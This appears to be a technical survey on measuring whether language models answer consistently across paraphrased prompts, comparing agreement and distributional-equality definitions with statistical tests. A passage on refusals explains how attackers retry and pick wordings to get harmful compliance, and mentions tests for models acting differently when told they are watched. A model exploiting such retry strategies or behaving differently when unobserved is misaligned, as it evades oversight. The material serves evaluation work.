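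A test that is sensitive to the exact text can reject equality even when the model hasn't changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProv* that companies often add their own instructions before a user's prompt. When the researchers added such instructions to prompts for an unchanged model, Model Equality Testing rejected equality 67% of the time. RUT, a newer test that ranks responses by the scores a trusted copy gives them, did so 53% of the time.

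AgentProv gives the model a task and several equivalent tools, such as different calendar programs, and records only which tool it picks. It uses 20 such tasks with 50 responses each, and its statistic is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of tool frequencies. When the added instructions were the same for both sets, the test rejected equality 7% of the time, close to its 5% level. It distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 different models and never rejected equality when comparing a model with itself.

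The 67% is a false-alarm rate only when the test is meant to show whether the company runs the advertised model. Added instructions change the distribution of the text, so those rejections are correct in a test of whether the output distribution has stayed the same. AgentProv ignores most of the change because it groups responses into a few answer classes, one for each tool. A tester who cares only about answers can similarly group paraphrases into one class and use a kernel that scores 1 when two responses fall in the same class. In the running example, the MMD is then the sum of squared differences between the class probabilities, 0.0122.

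### A test that leaves out one prompt's self-similarity

Distribution-based perturbation analysis, the method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, also compares similarity scores, but it omits one of the three terms of the identity. It works as follows:

1. Sample the same number of responses to the original prompt and to the edited one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of responses to the original prompt, and of every pair made up of one response to each prompt. The paper turns responses into vectors and uses the cosine of the angle between them.
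3. Measure how much the two collections of scores differ. The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate.
4. Shuffle the pooled responses, recompute everything, and derive a p-value as in any permutation test.

The method shuffles the responses rather than the scores, because scores that share a response depend on each other. Shuffling the responses makes the p-value valid when the distributions are equal, but the method has difficulty when they differ because it never compares the responses to the edited prompt with one another.

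In the earlier example, the original prompt gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and the edited prompt gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the similarity is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two outputs from the original prompt match half the time, and so do one output from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. The two collections of scores therefore have the same expected distribution, and the divergence between them tends to zero as the samples grow, although the total variation distance between the output distributions is 0.4.

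The test still rejects more than 5% of the time, but its power doesn't grow with the sample size. With $r$ responses per prompt and $r$ large, the observed difference between the two match rates varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.40/\sqrt r$. After shuffling, both sets are mixtures that give the first answer about 70% of the time, and the standard deviation of the difference is only about $0.26/\sqrt r$. The observed value therefore exceeds the threshold from the shuffled data about 20% of the time, regardless of $r$, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

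An ordinary comparison of the two shares would reach 80% power with about 20 responses per prompt. The similarity test's result also depends on which prompt the tester calls the original. If the 0.9 prompt came first, two of its own responses would match with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for one response from each prompt, and the test would easily detect the difference. Cosine similarities take many values, so exact cancellation is less likely in practice, but the test still omits the edited prompt's self-similarity. The tester can compute it from the responses already sampled.

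### Two responses to each wording

The MMD also gives a way to measure the average difference across many questions with few responses to each. For one question, sample two responses to the original wording, in classes $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two to the paraphrase, in classes $y_1$ and $y_2$. Then compute

$$\hat D = \mathbf 1[x_1=x_2] + \mathbf 1[y_1=y_2] - \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\mathbf 1[x_i=y_j],$$

where each $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the classes match and 0 otherwise. This is the estimator that Gao and colleagues use, applied to one question with exact matching of classes. Its expected value is the sum of squared differences between the two distributions, so averaging it over many questions gives an unbiased estimate of their mean squared distance.

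For a yes/no question, $\hat D$ can only be −1, 0 or 2. In the running example, it is 2 with probability 0.0172 and −1 with probability 0.0223, which gives the right average, 0.0122. A single value gives almost no information about its question, and a negative value is not an error.

A more obvious method is to compute each answer's share in the two small samples and square the differences. In the running example, this gives 0.175 on average, about 14 times too high. With only two responses, the shares differ mostly by chance, and squaring makes every chance difference positive. The estimator $\hat D$ avoids this by never comparing a response with itself.

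Two responses to each wording are enough for an unbiased estimate, but not an efficient one. If every question behaved like the running example, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power would need about 3,800 questions, or 15,200 responses. With ten responses to each wording, it would need about 160 questions, or 3,200 responses. For average agreement, the most efficient design was instead a single response to each wording on as many questions as possible. Here the test estimates a squared difference, and as long as the true difference is small, the noise in that estimate falls much faster than the number of responses to each wording grows. If the differences vary a lot between questions, the tester also needs enough questions to represent them.

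Like average agreement, the mean squared distance can hide uneven behavior. A mean of 0.0122 could come from the same gap on every question, or from rewording that turns a 100% chance of "Yes" into a 100% chance of "No" on about 0.6% of questions and has no effect on the others.

### Why failing to reject is not evidence of equality

A model may pass a two-sample test only because the sample was too small. With 50 responses per prompt, a model with unequal distributions passes the test in the running example about three times out of four. The 20 services that passed the Llama audit may also have passed only because the tests had limited power to detect small changes.

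Sampling more responses doesn't solve this, because with enough of them a test of exact equality rejects nearly every rewording. Whether two paraphrases pass can then depend mainly on how many responses the tester samples.

No other way of analyzing sampled responses can certify exact equality either. Suppose a procedure wrongly certifies unequal distributions as equal at most 5% of the time, however small their difference. If we take two equal distributions and shift the second by a total variation distance of $\eta$, the coupling lemma lets us draw responses from its old and new versions so that each pair differs with probability $\eta$. All $n$ responses are then the same with probability at least $1 - n\eta$, in which case the procedure gives the same verdict before and after the shift. Because $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, the procedure also certifies equal distributions at most 5%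 of the time.

The procedure certifies the altered pair at most 5% of the time, so it certifies the equal pair at most $5\% + n\eta$ of the time. With 1,000 responses and $\eta = 0.00001$, this is 6%. Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, the procedure certifies truly equal distributions at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying at random 5% of the time.

The indifference region that Wang and colleagues need for their sequential test reflects the same limit.

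### Testing for closeness within a margin

An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses by assuming that the distributions are at least a chosen margin $\theta$ apart. Rejecting this assumption is positive evidence that they are closer than $\theta$, and testing at the 5% level limits the probability of wrongly concluding this to 5%. Researchers first used such tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

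With two answers, the simplest version uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the difference between the probabilities of "Yes" is below $\theta$, and the other checks whether it is above $-\theta$. The prompts pass if both tests succeed at the 5% level, or equivalently, if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\theta$ and $\theta$.

If both wordings give "Yes" with probability 0.9 and the margin is 0.1, about 155 responses per prompt give an 80% chance of passing. That is fewer than the 213 needed to detect the gap in the running example, but the number rises quickly as the margin shrinks, to about 617 for a margin of 0.05 and about 15,400 for a margin of 0.01.

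Checking that two distributions match within a margin also takes more responses when they truly differ by less than that margin. The gap of 0.078 in the running example is within a margin of 0.1, but with 155 responses per prompt the pair would pass only about 17% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about 2,070 responses per prompt. Acharyya and colleagues collected 168,700 per prompt, which puts the gap between about 0.076 and 0.080. The distributions therefore differ, but by less than 0.1. Whether that counts as consistent depends on the tolerance chosen.

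Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, extend equivalence testing to whole distributions, with the MMD as the measure of distance. They take the square root, so the margin applies to the distance itself. For two answer classes this distance is $\sqrt2$ times the total variation distance, which makes it 0.110 in the running example. They propose two versions:

- **The normal version** estimates the squared distance and its standard error, and passes the pair if the estimate is far enough below $\theta^2$. It relies on the estimate following a bell curve. This approximation breaks down when the distance is close to zero, so with a small margin the test can pass too many pairs that it should fail.
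- **The bootstrap version** repeatedly resamples the observed responses to estimate how far a sample typically lies from the distribution that produced it. The pair passes only if the measured distance plus this sampling error is below $\theta$. It controls false passes better at small margins, but is less likely to pass pairs that really are close.

The bootstrap version is cautious because it relies on the triangle inequality. The true distance is at most the measured distance plus the error in each sample, and the test in effect treats these errors as always adding up.

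The tests take numerical vectors as input, so a tester has to convert text first. An answer class can become a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Free text can become an embedding, but the test can then show only that the embeddings have similar distributions, as measured by the kernel.

With many classes, limiting the total variation distance also requires a much stricter margin. With two classes, a distance of at most 0.1 corresponds to a sum of squared differences of at most 0.02. With 200 classes, guaranteeing the same limit requires a sum of at most 0.0002.

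Choosing the margin is the hardest part. A method from Liu and Gandy sets it to the smallest distance their test could detect with a given power. This shows what a particular sample can establish, but the margin shrinks as the sample grows and isn't tied to how large a change users would mind.

Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test for whether software has removed the influence of certain training data from a model. They check whether the altered model is closer to one trained without the data or to the original, instead of setting an absolute limit on the difference. A similar test for paraphrases could check whether a rewording moves the output distribution less than a known change of meaning does. The tester would then have to choose a suitable change of meaning instead of a margin.

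### Using the probabilities of tokens

All these estimates assume that the tester sees only text. With many models, the tester can also get the probability of each token, usually as a logarithm. If the answer is the first token of the response, the tester can read the probabilities 0.870 and 0.948 directly, without sampling.

Longer responses need sampling, but the number of possible strings no longer matters. Write $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ for the probabilities of a response $y$ under the two prompts. The total variation distance over strings is the sum of all the amounts by which $p$ exceeds $q$, which can be rewritten as an average under $p$:

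$$d = \sum_y \max\big(0,\, p(y)-q(y)\big) = \mathbb E_{y\sim p}\left[\max\left(0,\, 1-\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right].$$

To estimate the distance between the two output distributions, the tester samples responses to the first prompt and records their probabilities. The tester then runs the model on the second prompt followed by each response, which gives $q(y)$ without generating new text. Each term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same number is enough whether there are ten possible strings or $10^{255}$.

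In the running example, a "Yes" contributes 0, because it is more probable under the second wording, and a "No" contributes $1 - 0.052/0.130 = 0.6$. The average is $0.130 \times 0.6 = 0.078$. Estimating this average to within 0.01 would take about 1,560 responses, whereas comparing the shares of "Yes" in two samples would take about 12,500 in total.

The method measures the distance between distributions over strings. This is an upper limit on the distance between distributions over answer classes, because differences within a class can cancel. In the earlier example with "Yes.", "Yes, it is." and "No.", the two wordings give distributions that are 0.2 apart over strings and identical over classes.

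A small string distance therefore implies that the answers have similar probabilities, but the converse doesn't hold. If a model writes a long explanation before its answer, small changes in the probabilities at each token accumulate, and the string distance can be close to 1 even when the final "Yes" has the same probability under both wordings.

It is possible to estimate the class probabilities from the same data. The probability of class $a$ under the second prompt is

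$$P_{x'}(a) = \mathbb E_{y\sim p}\left[\mathbf 1[c(y)=a]\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

provided that every response the second prompt can produce is also possible under the first. This lets a tester reuse one set of responses for many paraphrases, but the ratios become erratic for long responses. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 at each token, independently, and follows a bell curve overall. After 100 tokens the ratio has a variance of about 8,100, so a handful of responses dominate the average. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the variance is only about 1.7, and the method works well.

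Both estimates require the model or service to report probabilities for text that the tester supplies, not just text it has generated. The tester also has to apply the same temperature and filtering rules as the software that produced the responses. The small variations that Fu and colleagues measured between runs of the same model further limit precision, because rounding errors also accumulate over a long response.

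### Enumerating the likely responses

If token probabilities are available, software can also list the likely responses and add up their probabilities instead of sampling. LLMchecker, by Gross and colleagues, does this for short continuations and uses a dead-end state for the tokens it leaves out.

The result has no sampling error, and the probability in the dead-end states is the total probability of the responses missing from the list. If the listed responses in class $a$ have a total probability of 0.60 and the dead-end states hold 0.05, the true probability of $a$ is between 0.60 and 0.65. If two prompts' intervals for $a$ don't overlap, their output distributions differ. If the intervals overlap, the distributions may still differ, but the intervals limit by how much.

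These limits are useful only if little probability is missing. Gross and colleagues report a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" with text leaning towards male terms over the next five tokens. If that chain misses two thirds of the total probability, as the earlier calculation allows, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to about 0.71.

Another experiment covered the ten tokens after "Our story", keeping 60% of the probability and at most three tokens at each step. Since $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.006, the chain could contain less than 1% of the probability of all continuations.

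The comparison of "player" with four near-synonyms covered sequences of three tokens. At each step, it kept enough tokens to reach 95% of the probability, up to nine tokens. This can leave out 14% of the total probability, or more where nine tokens fell short of 95%. The reported probabilities are all below about 0.2, so the omitted part could be as large as some of the differences between words. The differences are exact for the reduced chain but not necessarily for the full model.

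The chain grows quickly as more of the probability is kept, and how quickly depends on the model. For "The player won because", with the settings used for Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B needed about 17,000 states and 45 minutes, while Llama-2-7B needed about 188,000 states and nine hours. Gemma's probability is more concentrated, and its three most likely tokens cover 90% of it on average.

Limiting the number of candidate tokens at each step can greatly reduce the number of states to enumerate. For two tokens of text, enumeration with Gemma-2B required 9,637 states when up to 32,000 candidates could count towards a 90% share of the probability, and 499 when at most nine could. The reported probability of male-leaning text changed only from 0.005 to 0.004. Even so, each extra token of text multiplies the number of branches. Keeping 99% of the probability at each step could also still miss 63% of the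 total over 100 tokens. Enumeration is therefore best suited to labels and other answers of a few tokens, for which it can bound the difference between two wordings without a statistical test.

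## Which definition suits which use of a language model

Even a tester with unlimited samples has to decide whether to require agreement between sampled outputs or equality of output distributions. The choice depends mainly on whether a question has one good answer or many, and on who is worse off when answers vary.

### The case for agreement

Most users see a single answer rather than the distribution it was sampled from. Suppose a model recommends surgery half the time and physiotherapy the other half, however a patient describes the same condition. The model satisfies distributional equality exactly, but a patient who asks twice, or two patients with the same condition, will get contradictory advice half the time. Novikova and colleagues name medicine, law and finance as areas where conflicting answers are a particular problem, because people act on the answers.

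Measuring agreement can also reveal errors when nobody can check the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the fact that if a question has one right answer and two responses contradict each other, at least one response is wrong, although the contradiction does not show which. The average error rate for two prompts is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. In the running example, the 16.8% disagreement means that at least 8.4% of answers are wrong on average. If "Yes" is right, the true figure is 9.1%. For the surgery model, the bound is 25% if only one recommendation is right, whereas comparing its output distributions would reveal no problem.

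Fluri and colleagues tried such checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game. The engine scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 on 6.1% of the positions and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%. The researchers ran the engine deterministically, so these differences were not due to chance. They show that a system can give the same output every time it receives the same input and still give different outputs for equivalent inputs.

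### The case for equality

Many requests have no single best answer, and developers use sampling to get variety. Suppose a model writes stories whose main characters have one of ten occupations, all equally often, so that two stories share an occupation 10% of the time. By the earlier bounds, 90% agreement would require one occupation to appear in at least 90% of the stories. Training towards that target would make the stories repetitive, and Jiang and colleagues already found that responses to open-ended requests are highly similar.

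Equality permits any amount of variety as long as the wording does not change it. Unlike agreement, it therefore isolates the effect of wording.

Equality of output distributions sets no standard for how much variety is acceptable. The surgery model and the storyteller both pass, even though variety is a fault in the surgery model and a benefit in the storyteller.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

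Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, make the strongest claims for variety. They distinguish three goals:

- Bitwise determinism: the same prompt always produces exactly the same output.
- Distributional reproducibility: repeated runs follow the same output distribution, whatever the seed, hardware or batch.
- Semantic stability: the meaning or outcome stays the same when someone repeats or slightly rewords a request.

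They argue that developers should aim for distributional reproducibility and semantic stability, and should not make bitwise determinism the default. Distributional reproducibility is distributional equality for one prompt under changing conditions, and semantic stability is close to agreement between answer classes. The two can conflict, as in the surgery model, which is perfectly reproducible in distribution even though the meaning of its answers is not at all stable.

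In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on paraphrased, slightly altered and deliberately confusing versions. With greedy decoding, Claude kept between 79% and 82% of its original accuracy, depending on the task. With a majority vote over ten samples, it kept between 85% and 91%.

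This experiment compares one greedy answer with a vote over ten sampled answers, so it cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of voting. Voting also makes answers less variable. In the running example, 11 votes per wording raise agreement from 0.832 to 0.999. Voting does not require nondeterminism, because a server that uses a seed for each request, as in the software that LMSYS described, can reproduce all ten samples and the vote exactly. The result is evidence against relying on a single greedy answer, not against bitwise determinism.

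Some of the other evidence is unfinished. The paper labels one plot of accuracy against the number of samples as a placeholder, and attributes the pattern in its table of attack success rates to "our simulations". In that table, attacks on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 succeed 3% of the time under greedy decoding and 28% when attackers get eight samples, but these numbers should not count as measurements of a real model. The point about testing holds without them, because greedy decoding, like voting, hides rare answers.

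Joshi and colleagues accept that exact replay is essential for scientific audits, some forms of reinforcement learning, and regression tests, which check that a software update has not changed earlier behavior. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In one run, small numerical differences between the software that generated the outputs and the software that trained on them made the reward collapse partway through. Making the two computations identical prevented the collapse. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it, so identical computation was not necessary in that experiment.

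Benchmarking is another reason to want determinism. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and hardware have especially large effects on reasoning models and can change their accuracy. Two laboratories could then report different scores for the same model.

In finance, the main reason to require identical outputs is auditing. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, write that a bank may have to reproduce a decision for a regulator months or years later. They ran financial tasks 16 times under each condition. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, while a 120-billion-parameter model's outputs matched 12.5% of the time (95% interval 3.5% to 36%). They conclude that larger models are less deterministic, but size may not be the cause, because the models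 ran on different services and Suzuki found that the same model can vary more through one service than another.

They also treat any difference in the text as a failure. The regulatory phrases they quote require consistent and traceable decisions, clear accountability and proper documentation, which do not obviously depend on identical wording. A stored log would meet part of this need, but Suzuki points out that it cannot show that the system would still produce the same output.

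For systems that use tools, an auditor may need the steps as well as the decision. *Replayable Financial Agents (2026)* reports that Claude Sonnet repeated its decision in every trial on 41 of 50 compliance cases, but repeated its sequence of tools on only 22. With GPT-OSS 20B, the sequence repeated on 46 cases and the decision on 43, and in three cases the sequence stayed the same while the decision changed. Agreement on one therefore does not establish agreement on the other.

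Reducing variation does not have to make a system worse. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems (2026)* tested software that constrains how an agent carries out a task. Adding a check that rejects badly structured plans before the agent uses any tool made every tested configuration fully reproducible, and the success rate rose. These tasks had definite goals, so the result does not show that constraints are harmless for open-ended requests such as writing a story.

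### Six uses compared

| Use | Main requirement across wordings | Acceptable variation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | High agreement on the answer | Phrasing only |
| Medical recommendation | High agreement on the recommendation | Phrasing and minor detail |
| Story | Similar distributions of broad features | As much as readers want |
| Random choice | Equality with a stated distribution | Exactly what that distribution implies |
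| Refusal of a harmful request | A low limit on compliance for every wording | Phrasing of the refusal |
| Treating people alike | Equal probabilities for each decision | Depends on whether a lottery is acceptable |

A factual question usually has one right answer, so if sampled answers fall into different answer classes, some of them are wrong. High agreement also implies nearly equal distributions, so a separate test of equality is unnecessary unless its tolerance is much stricter. However, if a model is 60% sure of an answer, a developer can reach perfect agreement by making it always give that answer, which hides the doubt. Always stating the answer together with the doubt also produces perfect agreement, if the answer classes include expressions of uncertainty.

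Medical recommendations need agreement for the same reason, with a stricter threshold because people may act on a single response. When two treatments are equally good, the model should tell every patient that both are reasonable, and that answer can agree across wordings. Choosing between the treatments at random would satisfy equality but hide from the patient that there was a choice.

When a language model writes stories, any two outputs will differ, so comparing whole texts is impractical and uninformative. A developer can instead compare the distributions of features that users care about, such as genre, length or quality. *AlienBench (2026)* scores the novelty of model outputs. One model had a mean score of 5.16 on the original creative prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings. A user of any of the rewordings would have received more novel work on average, and a measure of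 agreement between stories would not have shown this. However, each model wrote only ten responses per rewording. One rewording also uses the phrase "alien world", so the prompts may not all ask for quite the same thing.

Neither definition is enough when a user asks for a random choice. If the user asks for a fair coin flip, two samples should agree half the time, and higher agreement is a defect. Equal distributions across wordings don't guarantee a fair flip, because a model that answers "heads" 90% of the time under every wording satisfies that definition. The requirement therefore has to specify the target distribution. The seed must also vary between requests, since a server that used one fixed seed would give every user the same result.

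Some tasks need one random choice followed by strict agreement between later outputs. In the game "20 Questions", one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes/no questions about it. *Demystifying the oracle (2026)* describes an educational version in which a language model answers and the player can ask the same question several times from the same point in the conversation. The answer can change because the model keeps only the text of the conversation between requests, and that text does not name an object. A developer could fix this by having the software pick an object at random and name it in text that only the model receives.

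Refusals need a different kind of requirement because the user may be trying to get past them. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time under every wording, it satisfies equality and has a pair agreement of about 98%, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker also chooses the wording, so the relevant measure is the highest probability of compliance over all wordings, not the average. Random tests may underestimate this maximum. In the chess experiments, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures by searching for bad positions with an optimizing algorithm as by picking positions at random. Under deterministic serving, repeating a failed wording doesn't help an attacker, but a wording that works once works every time.

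A model that refuses everything meets any limit on how often it complies with harmful requests. The developer therefore also needs a limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests, and both limits must hold for every wording of a request.

Equality of output distributions is the natural requirement for a policy that must treat people alike however they phrase a request. If "Yes" in the running example means approving an application, then out of 1,000 applicants using each wording, about 130 would be refused under the original and 52 under the other. If people from one region or background tend to use the original wording, they are refused 2.5 times as often for no good reason. The pair agreement of 0.832 does not show which group is refused more often, and an average over many wordings might hide the gap entirely.

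Whether equal output distributions are enough depends on the decision. A lottery for scarce school places can be fair even though two identical applicants get different results. A loan decision is supposed to rest on the applicant's finances, and Khatchadourian and Franco write that banks must show that identical customers get identical decisions. An applicant refused by chance has a reasonable complaint even if everyone faced the same chance, so a loan policy needs high agreement between sampled outputs as well.

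### Equality with a floor on self-agreement

One way to combine the definitions is to require that the output distributions of every pair of prompts be at most $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation distance. Where a question has one right answer, each prompt's self-agreement must also be at least $s$.

These conditions guarantee a level of pair agreement. By the identity given earlier, pair agreement equals the average self-agreement minus half the sum of squared differences. That sum is at most $2d^2$, because the increases in probability add up to $d$ and so do the decreases, and the squares of a set of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. Hence

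$$A \;\ge\; s - \varepsilon^2 .$$

If both wordings have self-agreement of at least $s=0.9$ and the distance between their output distributions is at most $\varepsilon=0.05$, pair agreement is at least 0.8975. The surgery model fails because its self-agreement is only 0.5. For a storyteller, only the distance limit applies. The running example passes with $s=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, but fails with $s=0.8$ because the original wording's self-agreement is 0.774.

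The combination also excludes a case that a plain requirement of 90% agreement allows. If a model approves every application in one wording and 90% in another, agreement is exactly 0.9, but all the refusals fall on people who use the second wording. A limit of 0.05 on the distance between the output distributions rules this out.

A model can meet both conditions and still have faults. If a question has two possible answers, a model with a self-agreement of 0.9 can give the less common one 5.3% of the time under every wording. A rare dangerous answer barely affects either condition. Someone also has to decide which questions have one right answer, because applying the self-agreement floor to a contested question rewards a model for always taking the same side.

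### Cross-prompt agreement measured against self-agreement

The other combination compares agreement across wordings with agreement between repeated answers to the same wording. A model passes if

$$\frac{S_p + S_q}{2} - A \;\le\; \tau ,$$

where $S_p$ and $S_q$ are the self-agreements of the two prompts and $\tau$ is a tolerance. This does not penalize a model for ordinary variety, so it suits stories as well as facts.

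*JudgeSense (2026)* makes this kind of comparison for language models that grade text. It compares agreement across paraphrased instructions with agreement across repeats of the same instructions, which serves as a ceiling. Rewording lowered agreement below the ceiling on all four tasks, by an average of 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for factuality, 0.045 for preference and 0.034 for relevance. All four drops were statistically significant, with 19 to 24 judges per task.

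A small loss can correspond to a much larger shift in a label's probability. By the identity, the left side of the condition is half the sum of squared differences, which equals $d^2$ for two possible labels. If the ceiling is the average of the two self-agreements and every item behaves alike, a loss of 0.034 means that rewording shifts the probability of a label by about 0.18. The same loss could come from 3.4% of items changing label completely while the rest stay the same. A tester who wants to keep shifts below 0.05 would need a tolerance of 0.0025.

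The running example has a loss of 0.006, so it passes with $\tau = 0.01$ even though its distributions are unequal. The surgery model passes with a loss of zero. With many answer classes, two prompts can pass even if they never give the same answer. In the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 200, the loss for two such prompts is 0.01.

The choice of baseline also changes what a test finds. *Compared to What?* found 14 significant effects of specific prompt edits when it used repeated sampling as the baseline. Twelve of them were no longer significant when it used harmless paraphrases instead. The two tests used different statistics, and the paper does not attribute the whole difference to the baseline. Still, repeated sampling is the appropriate baseline for consistency, because a paraphrase baseline treats the model's sensitivity to wording as normal variation.

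### What a consistent model can still get wrong

A model that always gives the same wrong dose of a drug has perfect agreement and equal output distributions, and it passes both combined specifications. Consistency tests can find errors only where the model's answers vary, so they need to be paired with accuracy tests.

Both definitions can also miss errors in how answers change when the facts change. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions and found that it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect with more crimes on record. Each decision might be stable under paraphrase even though the change between them goes in the wrong direction. Their framework therefore covers rules of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the answers must be related in that way". Invariance under paraphrase is the simplest such rule. Another is that a model that gives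 Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

Requiring invariance across paraphrases can be a mistake when the wording carries information. "My tummy hurts, can I have one of these pills?" and "I have abdominal pain, may I take one of these tablets?" ask nearly the same question, but the first is more likely to come from a child. Since the right dose depends on age, a good answer to the first might ask how old the user is. Requiring the same answer to both prompts would penalize that better response. The tester can leave such pairs out of the paraphrase relation or state the user's age in both prompts.

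Other cues carry information that should not affect whether a model helps with a dangerous request. Joshi and colleagues propose tests that add to a prompt either a warning that a safety team is watching or an assurance that nobody will see the answer. Prompts that differ only in these cues belong in the paraphrase relation.

Novikova and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may have benefits, including answers adapted to different users and a reason for users to check what they read. Differences between answers are a useful adaptation only if they match what users need, and random variation does not do this. Inconsistency gives a reason to check only to people who ask the same question more than once, because a single answer gives no sign that another attempt would have contradicted it.

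Variation can be useful to someone who collects many answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)* measured how much models' labels for a text varied across 64 versions of the instructions. It used Gini impurity, the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 64 differ, which is one minus the self-agreement. For most models, Gini impurity was higher on texts where three human coders had also disagreed. The exception was Mistral 7B, which showed no statistically significant difference. Training a model to give the same label under every wording would remove this signal without making the texts less ambiguous.
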